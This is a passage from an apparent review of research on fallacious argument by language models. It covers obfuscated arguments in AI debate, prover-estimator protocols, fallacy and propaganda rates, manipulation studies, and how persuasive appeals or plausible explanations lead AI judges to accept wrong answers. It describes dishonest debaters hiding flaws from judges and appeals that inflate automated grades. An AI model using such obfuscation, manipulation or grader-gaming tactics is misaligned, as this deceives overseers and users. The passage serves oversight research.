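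Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for defending any false conclusion. The debater picks a related statement that is about 50% likely to be true, then claims that the statement is true and that the conclusion follows from it. If the statement is true, the second claim must be false. The debater then defends each claim in the same way. In a version they work out in formal logic, exactly one of the resulting claims is false however often the debater repeats this, so after ten rounds the false claim is one of 1,024.

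If an argument of n claims contains one flaw, a judge who checks k claims at random has a k/n chance of finding it. With 1,024 claims, a judge who makes 20 checks finds the flaw about 2% of the time, and a 90% chance of finding it requires 922 checks. Because the flawed argument passes 20 checks 98% of the time and a sound one always passes, a judge who began undecided should be only about 50.5% sure of the conclusion after 20 clean checks. A judge who treats those checks as proof will accept false conclusions almost as readily as true ones, which makes obfuscation a sophistical tactic even if every claim the judge checks is true.

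Random checks do much better if a conclusion can be wrong only when many of its supporting claims are wrong. If at least 100 of 1,000 claims would have to be false, 20 random checks will find at least one false claim about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments that are robust in this way or short enough to search. They thought many important decisions would need arguments that are neither.

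### Prover–estimator debate

The problem matters to anyone who wants to rely on debate for safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a model is safe, requires, among other things, a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed such a protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

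Under their protocol, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, answers a question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that the subclaims are true, separately and in combination. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its estimate too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and the process repeats until it reaches a subclaim that a human can judge. The prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error, positive if the prover chose the right direction and negative if it didn't.

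Suppose a dishonest prover supports a false conclusion with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the argument to hold, and neither model can identify which one is false. The estimator can report that exactly one is false and give each a 90% probability of being true. If the prover picks one and claims that 90% is too low, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so its average gain is zero. The average is also zero if it claims that 90% is too high. The prover could expect to gain only if it were better than the estimator at locating the flaw, and the protocol assumes that the two models have similar abilities.

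An honest prover, meanwhile, may have little to gain from challenging a dishonest estimator. If all ten subclaims are true, the estimator can still say that one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. It then denies a true conclusion but is only 0.1 out on each subclaim, so the prover earns very little for exposing the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be ρ-stable. This means that whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. If ρ is small, the conclusion does not depend heavily on any one subclaim.

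For ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10. If the conclusion is instead that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 do, an estimator that denies it must claim that at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. It must therefore give at least one of them a 26% chance of being wrong (17 ÷ 66). This gives the prover a much larger error to expose, and ρ is about 4. Rewards also grow from round to round, so an honest prover recovers its earlier losses when the estimator can no longer defend its account.

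Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover that has a stable argument and can answer its own subclaims can expect a minimum reward against any estimator. They also prove that for every dishonest prover there is an estimator, using not much more computation, that keeps the prover's average reward low. Three of the co-authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by the way it defined stability.

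True arguments lose under this protocol if they are unstable. Many mathematical proofs are unstable because one bad step ruins the result. The paper suggests having a proof-checking program verify those and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol online in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes replied that it should not greatly change anyone's view of the problem, because a judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She had wanted a way to identify the honest arguments among these, which the protocol doesn't provide for her original examples. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, thought the result should count as significant news for most people who knew of the problem. The protocol does make stable arguments much easier to check, but it is unknown how many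 true conclusions have one. Several independent pieces of evidence can provide a stable argument, though a judge may not be able to tell whether they are independent.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the approach. The opponent can win immediately by showing that an argument depends too heavily on small errors, and otherwise picks a subclaim at random. If a prover claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support its conclusion when a majority do not, it must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers it cites as support, so one random check will find a false report at least 25% of the time. If it claims that 50 of 99 papers agree, a single false report could change the majority, and the opponent would have to check all 50.

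The chance of catching a false conclusion shrinks with each level of argument. With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching it, and 300 debates catch it about 99% of the time. Checking every claim would take far more work, since an argument with 99 subclaims at each level has about 970,000 claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. A protocol that handles more fragile arguments would need information about how people reach their judgments or how the questions are related.

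### Training models to play the game

These theorems concern the best available strategies, which a model may never learn in training. The proof about the estimator shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure for building it requires the correct answers, so nobody could run that procedure on a hard question.

Guan and Hou (2026) tried ordinary training instead in *When Debate Fails*. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters as prover and estimator, and gave them multiple-choice questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. Stronger models judged the final subclaims by majority vote. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to those verdicts, and trained the prover by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch to earn more reward.

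Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did little better. The estimator's errors kept fluctuating, and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%, even though it had the passage.

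Guan and Hou say this does not refute the theory, but they blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. Their evidence doesn't establish that mismatch. The models were small even for 2026, the debates were shallow, and the smallest prover barely changed during training, so it had hardly begun to respond to the incentives. A prover that can't write a coherent subclaim also can't give a stable argument. The experiment also included no arguments built to hide a flaw, so it didn't test the estimator on the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

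## How often language models argue fallaciously

Researchers have also counted fallacies and related tactics in model outputs outside staged debates, and the results depend heavily on what the user requests. A user may ask for an argument, ask for a persuasive one, or ask for a particular fallacy by name. An unrequested fallacy is a fault in the model's arguing, but one written on request mostly shows that the model follows instructions.

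### When someone asks for an argument

In *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2025) asked models to argue an assigned side on 100 topics and had GPT-4 check every argument against a list of 13 fallacies. They then repeated the test with a prompt that told the models to avoid fallacies, defined them and gave two examples.

| Model | Fallacious after a plain request | Fallacious after a warning |
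|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 21% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 18% |
| Llama-2 7B | 55% | 21% |
| Llama-2 7B with retrieved Wikipedia passages | 37% | 19% |

These models are now several generations old, so the rates are historical. Much of the gap between the models' rates came from circular reasoning, such as arguing that AI harms employment because it is bad for the job market. Mouchel and colleagues report that GPT-4 detected it in 29 of Llama-2's 100 arguments, 21 of Mistral's and three of ChatGPT's. If circular reasoning were not counted, the rates would be 26%, 17% and 18%. Faulty generalisation, which draws a broad conclusion from too little evidence, was more evenly spread, at 9 to 13 arguments per model.

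The labels are doubtful. In a later test, one model had to argue against the statement that executives work hard. It wrote that they are lazy, which GPT-4 labelled a faulty generalisation. Another had to oppose letting companies decide workers' pay. It wrote only that companies should not decide it, which GPT-4 labelled not fallacious. Neither answer gives a reason, so it is hard to see why one is a fallacy and the other isn't.

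When three people saw GPT-4's label and said whether they agreed with it, the majority agreed 95.5% of the time. But when people chose a label themselves for each of 200 arguments, at least two of the three chose the same one for only 47% of them. Seeing GPT-4's label first probably made it easier to accept.

Mouchel and colleagues also tried to train the fallacies out. They took 1,968 existing arguments and had ChatGPT write four fallacious alternatives to each, which gave 7,872 pairs. Llama-2 and Mistral first learned to imitate the original arguments, then to prefer the original in each pair. The new part of the method, called fallacy-informed preference optimisation, attaches a small classifier to the model. During training the classifier has to name the fallacy in each bad argument, and errors on common fallacies cost more. The quantity that training reduces is:

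total loss = preference loss + λ × classification loss

λ sets how much the classification counts. A high value reduced fallacies further but made the arguments worse, and the team settled on 0.3. On 400 test topics, the fallacy rate fell from 34.5% after imitation alone to 17% for Llama-2, and from 32.5% to 19.5% for Mistral.

All of Llama-2's improvement came from faulty generalisations, which fell from 27.5% to 7%, while appeals to emotion and false dilemmas each rose from 1% to 2.5%. On 100 topics from a different debate collection, its overall fallacy rate fell only from 58% to 45%, and faulty generalisations rose slightly, from 17% to 18%. The model had apparently learned to avoid them on only one kind of topic. A warning in the prompt had also cut the untrained Llama-2's fallacy rate by more than half, though on a different set of topics.

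No comparable count of fallacies seems to exist for current models. The nearest substitute is *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026), which covers persuasion more broadly. It simulated conversations that began with questions from Reddit and looked for 40 persuasion techniques in the replies of five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All but three of the 7,657 replies contained at least one. The most common technique, "logical appeal", appeared in 69% of replies, but honest advisers also give reasons. Framing came second at 34%, about 29 percentage points more than in popular human replies to the same questions. People relied more on negative emotion and personal stories, and only people made threats.

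*Argument Collapse* (2026) compares how models and people structure long arguments. After a paragraph of rebuttal, models moved straight to a proposal 36% of the time, compared with 18% for people, who were about twice as likely as models to continue the rebuttal. Models may therefore give objections less attention, although a short rebuttal can still be a good one.

### When someone tells a model to persuade

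Poungpeth and colleagues also told the same models to be as persuasive as possible. Framing rose by 18 percentage points, and encouragement to reflect fell from about a fifth of replies to 3.7%.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on real people, who exchanged at least five messages with it. The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a public policy. An AI judge then looked for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, maligning other people, and false urgency. The judge found a cue in 8.8% of the model's replies when its instructions were to argue for one side without deceiving anyone, and in 30.3% when its instructions were to use such cues.

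The extra cues made no significant difference to participants' policy views. Both versions of the model changed those views by similar amounts, and by more than a set of written cards did. How often a model uses such cues is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues measure the two separately. They count manipulation as a harm whether or not it succeeds, because it undermines a person's ability to reason about the choice.

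*When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) examined a more extreme assignment, writing propaganda. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 wrote articles supporting theses taken from 1,000 news stories, once as propaganda and once as ordinary articles. Although the title refers to agents, each model worked alone, without the planning and posting that an agent could do. One detector classified whole articles, with an F1 score of 0.98 on test data. Others identified particular techniques in individual sentences, with an average F1 score of 0.82.

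The detector classified as propaganda 99% of the propaganda articles written by GPT-4o and Mistral and 77% of those written by Llama. It gave the same label to none of GPT-4o's ordinary articles, 14% of Llama's and 25% of Mistral's. Some of these labels on ordinary articles were probably mistakes, though three human reviewers agreed closely with the detector on a sample of Llama's articles.

All three models used more loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving (appeals to national or group feeling) than human propagandists did. GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often as people did, while Llama and Mistral used name-calling less often than people did. The technique counts are less reliable than the classification of whole articles, because the detectors react to words regardless of context. One detector labeled "praying for our state following the earthquake" as flag-waving. Jose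 and colleagues dropped a sixth technique, casting doubt on someone's credibility, because the detector and the human reviewers rarely agreed on it.

Instructing GPT-4o not to write propaganda had almost no effect when the user then asked for it. Training worked much better. Jose and colleagues paired each propaganda article with an ordinary one on the same thesis, used the pairs to train Llama 3.1 in three ways, and asked each version for propaganda on 250 new theses.

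| Version of Llama 3.1 | Classified as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 77% | 24.1 |
| Trained to prefer the ordinary article | 28% | 5.3 |
| Trained to imitate the ordinary article | 14% | 5.7 |
| Trained to do both at once | 10% | 1.8 |

Two people reviewed 50 articles from the last version of the model; one found a single article that was propaganda, and the other found none. These figures don't show whether the model can still write a forceful but fair editorial, which uses some of the same language as propaganda. They are also weak evidence about the fallacies in Mouchel and colleagues' list, since a calmly worded article can be entirely circular.

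### When someone asks for a fallacy by name

For *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four recent models to avoid claims using three tactics, and collected 23,990 responses. Whataboutism responds to a claim by pointing to someone else's wrongdoing, ad hominem attacks the person who made it, and a red herring changes the subject. For example, a red herring response to the claim that Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might ask whether Qatar should have hosted the tournament. Most requests named the tactic. The 80 claims ranged from plainly true to plainly false, and two AI judges scored each response.

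| Model | Refused | Complied and named the fallacy | Complied with no label or disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 51% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 33% | 14% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1% | 31% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3% | 19% | 80% |

About a third of all responses named the manipulation while producing it. Claude did so nearly every time it complied, and a quarter of its responses also carried disclaimers that undercut the argument. Claude and GPT-5.5 refused at similar rates, but GPT-5.5 supplied an unmarked fallacy over 40 times as often as Claude, a difference that would not show up in a test that recorded only refusals.

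The label warns the person who asked for the fallacy, but that person can delete it before posting the argument. The label is also weak evidence that a model would recognise the same fallacy in its ordinary writing, because the request usually named the fallacy.

Claude refused most often when the claim was true (54%) and least often when it was open to dispute (39%). In eight responses, it declined to deflect from a claim because the claim was true. Averaged across all four models, however, the refusal rate varied little with the content of the claim, ranging only from 19% to 30% over the 80 claims. For Claude and GPT-5.5, it varied greatly with how the request was phrased. The percentages in the table therefore depend on the benchmark's mix of requests.

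The two judges agreed 98% of the time on whether a response named its fallacy, but only 85% of the time on whether it contained a red herring. Kanke did not have people check the judges' verdicts, and two models can make the same mistake.

### Whether stronger models make more human mistakes

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, asked 38 models what follows from sets of premises. They chose the 383 problems using a psychological theory of human reasoning. According to the theory, people treat a premise as a list of possibilities and, when they learn something new, too quickly discard the possibilities that don't seem to match. For example, many people who are told that a woman is either quiet and clever or tall and athletic, and then that she is quiet, would conclude that she is clever. But she could be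 quiet, tall and athletic without being clever.

Richardson and colleagues calculated the share of each model's wrong answers that matched the fallacy the theory predicts. This share tended to be larger in models that rank higher on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was 0.36, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings are identical.

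The share describes only the make-up of a model's errors, so a higher share in stronger models does not mean that they commit more fallacies. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 problems wrong and another gets 45 wrong, and each makes 18 errors that match the theory. The share is 30% for the first and 40% for the second, although both committed the same number of predicted fallacies. Richardson and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's ranking and either its overall accuracy or the proportion of all its answers that were predicted fallacies.

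An earlier study, *Humans in Humans Out* (2023), reported that newer models committed more human-like fallacies, in 34% of judgments by GPT-4 compared with 18% by GPT-3. It tested only three OpenAI models on 61 problems, so the larger study is better evidence.

The resemblance to people seems to be more than coincidence. The order of the premises makes no difference in logic, but changing it affects people's answers, and reversing it led most of the 38 models to correct a significant number of their fallacies. Richardson and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the pattern from human reasoning in their training data, or from later training on people's preferences, but they didn't test either explanation.

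The set included only problems where the theory predicts a fallacy, so the average accuracy of 41% doesn't measure how often models reason badly in ordinary use. The strongest models tested were from early 2025. The problems also have no opponent or audience, so a wrong answer is an error rather than a tactic for winning an argument.

### Tactics that nobody seems to have counted

All these studies score one passage at a time, whether a sentence, a reply or an article. This can detect circular reasoning, personal attacks or appeals to fear, but not tactics that take several turns. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have counted how often models use motte-and-bailey arguments, burden shifting or definitional regress over a conversation.

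Some recent work comes close to measuring how often models argue fallaciously. *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (2026) compares how models and human debaters defend themselves against attacks on their character, and treats such attacks as a way of shifting the burden of proof. It does not study how often models shift the burden themselves. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) includes burden shifting as a debating style that a model can adopt on instruction. In one example, the model opens by saying that it would like to shift the burden of proof to its opponent. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) tests how well models resist fallacies but does not measure how often they commit them.

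*Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) notes that most research on debates between models evaluates the final answer, and that even studies of the arguments themselves had not measured whether later turns add anything or return to earlier points. *Argument Collapse* counts how often a writer goes from conceding a point back to supporting the main claim. People did this slightly more often than models (47% against 41%). But honest writers do this too, and the count doesn't record whether the writer had just given up the claim they return to.

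A count of these tactics would need a sensible denominator, because a model can retreat to a modest claim only if someone challenges the bold one. Suppose users challenge a model in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and it answers 20 of those challenges with a motte-and-bailey argument. The rate is 2% of conversations but 20% of challenges, and the second figure is what matters to a user who argues back. Poungpeth and colleagues gave their simulated users 15 styles of response, only two of which involved correcting the model or arguing with it. Real users would also be better than simulated ones, since Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues when a simulated person took the participant's place.

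## What leads judges to accept wrong answers

Researchers test whether a misleading argument persuades a judge, either a person or a model, by presenting it without a rebuttal and recording the verdict. Counting the fallacies in a model's output doesn't show whether they persuade anyone.

Testing whether a tactic is sophistical requires both true and false claims, but most of these experiments have used only false claims or claims with no agreed answer. They can show that a tactic persuades, but not whether it helps false claims as much as true ones.

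### Appeals added to wrong solutions

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether remarks unrelated to mathematics can raise the grade of a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote flawed solutions to problems from six collections, from simple arithmetic to university-level questions, and people checked the solutions. Fourteen AI judges then graded each solution from 0 to 5, once as written and once with one of seven persuasive appeals added. The table covers four of the judges, which gives 24 combinations of judge and collection for each appeal.

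| What the appeal invokes | Combinations where the score rose | Average change where it rose | Average change over all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own past verdicts | 22 | +3.6% | +3.2% |
| The writer's effort, as a favour to return | 23 | +2.3% | +2.2% |
| The judge's role as a logical grader | 20 | +2.3% | +1.8% |
| An expert's approval | 18 | +2.5% | +1.5% |
| The judge's intelligence (flattery) | 16 | +1.2% | +0.4% |
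| Wide agreement | 11 | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| The writer's hardship | 7 | +0.9% | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues emphasise the averages in the third column, which leave out every case where an appeal lowered the grade. The last column, calculated from their published scores, includes those cases and shows that invoking wide agreement or hardship slightly lowered the grade. The largest single rise was 8%, when GPT-3.5 raised its average grade for a set of competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o's grades fell in 28 of its 42 combinations.

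Larger models were not reliably harder to sway, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was swayed more often than the 8-billion one. Combining two appeals could raise grades more than either did alone. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, invoking its past verdicts raised grades by 2.4% on average and invoking its role as a grader raised them by 1.5%, but the two together raised them by 7.8%. This was the most effective of the 21 possible pairs, so it is not typical. Telling this judge to ignore persuasion worked against only some appeals. Asking it to reason step by step tended to inflate grades further, because the judge often worked the appeal into its justification.

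Hwang and colleagues compared each wrong solution with and without the appeal, which isolates the appeal's effect. However, they had no correct solutions graded, so they can't show that these appeals raise the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones. There is some reason to expect this, since a correct solution that already scores 5 can't score higher. An expert's approval would be evidence if it were genuine, but anyone can claim it and the judge had no way to check.

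### When a plain explanation is enough

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. The models judged answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. Of the answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were right. Each judge saw the image, the question and the answer, with or without an explanation written by GPT-5.4 mini.

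| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| An ordinary justification | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| An argument using one of 41 persuasion techniques | 70.1% | 87.4% |

An ordinary justification raised acceptance by 12.7 percentage points for wrong answers and 10.7 points for right ones, so it worked as a sophistical tactic on these judges even though it was not written deceptively. If half of all answers were right, the chance that an accepted answer was right would fall from 57% to 55%. Overall accuracy in the experiment fell by less than two points, so someone who looked only at accuracy would not notice how many more wrong answers the judges accepted.

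This is a surprising result, because an explanation gives a judge details to compare with the image, and that ought to help right answers more. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers (d′) from its general reluctance to accept any answer (c). If W is the share of wrong answers it rejects and R the share of right answers it rejects, then:

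d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. Using the average rates in the table, adding an ordinary justification moves c from −0.46 to −0.84 but d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61. The judges became much more willing to accept answers but hardly any better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues calculated c and d′ for each judge and found a clear average shift in c but none in d′.

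Explanations persuaded judges only when they supported the particular answer. Generic filler in place of an explanation made judges slightly more reluctant to accept an answer, and an explanation taken from a different question made them far more reluctant. Of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect", judges later accepted between 36% and 39% when shown a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when shown filler.

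Not knowing the right answer only partly explains why judges accept wrong ones. On 70 easy questions, the judges answered correctly 93% of the time when asked directly, but rejected only 84% of the deliberately wrong answers. Persuasive arguments cut the rejection rate to 77%.

The effect of explanations varied widely between judges. The eight open-weight models rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when they saw explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected them slightly more often, though explanations did mislead Luna on a separate set of images. Remedies also varied in effectiveness. Instructing models to judge conservatively raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers with persuasive arguments by 22.7 points, but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point.

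### Does rhetoric matter?

Cai and colleagues also had three models rate how rhetorical the arguments were for each of the 41 persuasion techniques. These ratings had a correlation of 0.00 with how much each technique misled the judges. Threats were rated the most rhetorical and dense factual detail the least, yet they reduced the rejection of wrong answers by similar amounts (15.2 and 14.4 points, respectively).

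This result does not necessarily contradict Hwang and colleagues, who found that rhetoric raises grades, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Hwang and colleagues added a rhetorical appeal to complete worked solutions, so their judges saw a plausible argument with or without it. Even without flattery, Qwen 2.5 14B gave the wrong solutions an average of 3.5 out of 5. Some of that may be fair partial credit. There was no condition in which judges saw only the final answer, so we can't tell how much of the score was due to the working.

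The closest comparison in the multimodal experiment is between an ordinary justification and a persuasive argument, which led judges to accept wrong answers at almost identical rates, 70.3% and 70.1%. These figures might not reveal an effect as small as the one Hwang and colleagues found. A 3% rise in a grade of 3.5 is about a tenth of a point, which would often leave a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" unchanged. The most effective techniques also differed between the multimodal judges, so an average over 14 judges could hide a technique that sways only a few. Most likely, having any plausible argument matters more than rhetoric, which adds a small effect that depends on the judge.

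These results limit what a detector that looks for rhetoric can do. It could flag the flattery and claims of expert approval in the maths experiment, which would help catch people trying to game an automated grader. But it would miss the ordinary justifications, which misled the multimodal judges as much as the persuasive arguments did. Its scores also could not rank arguments by how misleading they are. Akbulut and colleagues' finding about manipulative cues suggests that these limits also apply to arguments aimed at people.

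To catch a plausible explanation of a wrong answer, a detector has to check its claims against the image or other evidence. An easier test is to run the judge with and without the explanation and see whether the verdict changes. A change shows that the verdict depends on the explanation, but not which verdict is right, because explanations also lead judges to accept right answers they would otherwise have rejected.

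### Fallacies aimed at models

In 2023, Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues ran LOGICOM, an early attempt to measure how models respond to fallacies (*How Susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, 2024). GPT-3.5 tried to convince either another copy of itself or GPT-4 of 200 claims, two opposing claims on each of 100 contested topics, such as whether declawing a cat should be legal. In one condition, a helper model rewrote the persuader's messages to include fallacies.

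GPT-3.5 ended up agreeing with 37% of the claims when the persuader used fallacies and 29% when it argued normally. For GPT-4, the figures were 67% and 37%. The paper's summary says that fallacies convinced the models 41% and 69% more often, but the figures above give increases of 28% and 81%. The fallacious persuader had a helper, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Payandeh and colleagues also tried a helper that improved the arguments without fallacies. On 28% of claims, GPT-4 resisted the arguments made with this helper but gave in to the fallacious ones, while the reverse happened on fewer than 1%.

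LOGICOM can't directly show that fallacies favour false claims, because its topics have no agreed answers. But its 200 claims form opposing pairs on 100 topics, and GPT-4 agreed with an average of 134 claims when it faced fallacies. On average, it must therefore have accepted both opposing claims on at least 34 topics, in separate conversations, and it can't have been right both times. Fallacious reasoning may not be the only cause, because the helper's instructions listed false information among the fallacies it could use.

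*Truth or Sophistry?*, published in 2026, replaced contested topics with 1,952 factual questions. Its benchmark, LoFa, pairs nearly every question with ten arguments for a wrong answer, each built on a different fallacy. For example, oxygen is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, but an argument might say that sand covers the ground and consists mostly of silicon dioxide, so the answer must be silicon. The test has three steps:

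1. The model answers the question, and the test continues only if it is right.
2. The user asserts the wrong answer without any argument, and the test ends if the model accepts it.
3. The user presents up to three rounds of fallacious argument and repeats the question after each.

The score is the share of remaining cases in which the model has not switched to the wrong answer after three rounds. Expressions of uncertainty count as resistance. The table gives averages over four question sets for models released in 2023 and 2024.

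| Model | All ten fallacies | Equivocation | Straw man | Circular reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 20% | 45% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77% | 29% | 57% | 93% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 80% | 78% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 87% | 85% | 93% |

*Truth or Sophistry?* concludes that fallacies of distraction and distortion mislead models more than flawed reasoning does. Equivocation and straw men account for most of that pattern. The paper counts personal attacks and red herrings as distractions, but Llama 3.1 405B resisted them 90% and 89% of the time, respectively. Appeals to authority, which the paper classifies inconsistently, were GPT-4's main weakness. On one set of questions, it resisted only 39% of them. Prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step on that set improved its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points, but slightly reduced its resistance to appeals to authority.

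LoFa compares its fallacious arguments with the bare false claim, which the model has already declined to accept. This rules out models that agree with anything a user says once. However, the model that wrote the arguments could use invented facts as well as real ones, so a model that changed its answer may have trusted false evidence rather than followed a fallacy. Separating these explanations would require arguments that reason soundly from the same invented facts. LoFa also doesn't test fallacious arguments for right answers on models that started out wrong. It therefore shows that the arguments can move models from truth to falsehood, but not that they work better in that direction.

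### Legal cases with no agreed answer

In some settings, a judge is supposed to be open to persuasion. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the human judges had disagreed. They asked models in 20 configurations to decide each case from the facts alone, then gave them an argument that GPT-5.1 had written for the other side.

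When this argument appeared in a fresh prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in as few as 7% of trials, and Qwen3-32B in as many as 93%. Gemini's changes may not reflect any persuasion, since about 8% of its decisions differed from its usual one even when it saw no arguments.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, in one configuration, changed 11% of its decisions when the argument came in a fresh prompt but 55% when it came as a reply to the model's earlier decision. The arguments came from the same collection, so legal merit is unlikely to explain the gap. Suttle and Lillis attribute it to sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user. GPT-5.1, by contrast, changed its decisions less often when it could see the earlier ones.

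This experiment compares the model's decision with the one it made before reading the argument. Competent judges had disagreed about every case, so neither outcome counts as wrong, and the experiment shows only that the arguments persuade. In their main experiment, where the models heard both sides, Suttle and Lillis looked for what made an argument win. An advocate model given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat the same model without one in all eight match-ups, mostly by small margins, so legal content seems to have some influence.

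The models consistently ranked GPT-4o the least persuasive of four advocates, but neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments did. The graduates are a weak standard, though, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

### Emotional wording and human readers

Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) studied human judges in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*. They took 200 short fallacious arguments from a collection of teaching examples and had four models rewrite them to stir an emotion, using loaded words, imagery or a personal story. This produced 800 new versions. Three people read each argument, said which of five fallacies it contained, if any, and rated how convincing it was.

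The emotional rewriting made it harder for readers to name the fallacy in an argument. Their average F1 score fell from 0.56 on the originals to about 0.48 on the emotional versions. They also missed about 14% of the fallacies altogether, up from about 9%. Yet they found the emotional versions hardly more convincing, and most ratings in the experiment were the lowest available, "not convincing at all".

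Part of the fall in F1 may come from the rewriting, which kept the original fallacy in only 89% of cases in a preliminary check. Chen and colleagues then dropped the rewriting style that most often changed the reasoning and picked models that preserved it well, but a reader who correctly named a changed fallacy would still have been marked wrong.

Readers who reported fear (F1 score of 0.28) or sadness (0.34) did worse at naming fallacies than those who reported enjoyment (0.53). This is only a correlation. Readers often didn't feel the emotion the argument was meant to evoke, and the arguments that frightened people may have contained harder fallacies.

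Chen and colleagues compared each fallacious argument with its emotional version but included no sound arguments, so their experiment can't show whether emotional wording helps bad arguments more than good ones. Readers may have become worse at telling fallacious arguments from sound ones, or just less inclined to call anything a fallacy. Chen and colleagues could separate these explanations by having the same models rewrite sound arguments too. If readers also wrongly flagged fewer of the sound arguments after the rewrite, the emotional wording would have made them less suspicious in general.

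## How automated fallacy detectors work

Chen and colleagues found that people often fail to name the fallacy in a short argument, so even an imperfect automatic detector could be useful. Researchers have been collecting labelled examples of fallacies to build such detectors since about 2017. They divide the work into four tasks: deciding whether a passage is fallacious, naming the fallacy, marking the words that contain it, and rewriting the passage without it.

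### Four tasks on one passage

Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) describes a competition for fallacy detectors and includes a sample comment from a thread about used cars. The writer has given up on Hondas. A friend's Civic died at 80,000 miles, and the transmission in the writer's own CR-V failed twice. The writer concludes that the whole brand is overrated, regardless of the reliability charts.

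For the first task, detection, the correct output is "fallacy". For classification, it is "hasty generalisation", because two cars are too small a sample to judge a brand that has sold millions. A detector can only output the labels its designers gave it.

Marking the words is harder to score, because a detector can be partly right. Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023), in *MAFALDA*, mark the shortest unbroken run of sentences that contains both the premises and the conclusion. The Honda comment has five sentences. Suppose annotators marked sentences 2 to 4, and a detector marked 4 and 5 with the right label. Half of what it marked is correct, so its precision is 1/2. It found one of the three sentences, so its recall is 1/3. F1 is then:

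F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.40

The last task, repair, has no single right answer. One possible repair is "Two Hondas I know well broke down, so I would check the charts before buying one." This is reasonable, but it leaves out the claim that the brand is overrated. Repairing that claim would require better evidence.

### A fine-tuned classifier

One kind of detector starts from a fairly small language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that has learned general patterns of language by filling in missing words. Researchers then train it further on labelled arguments, which they call fine-tuning. It processes the Honda comment as follows:

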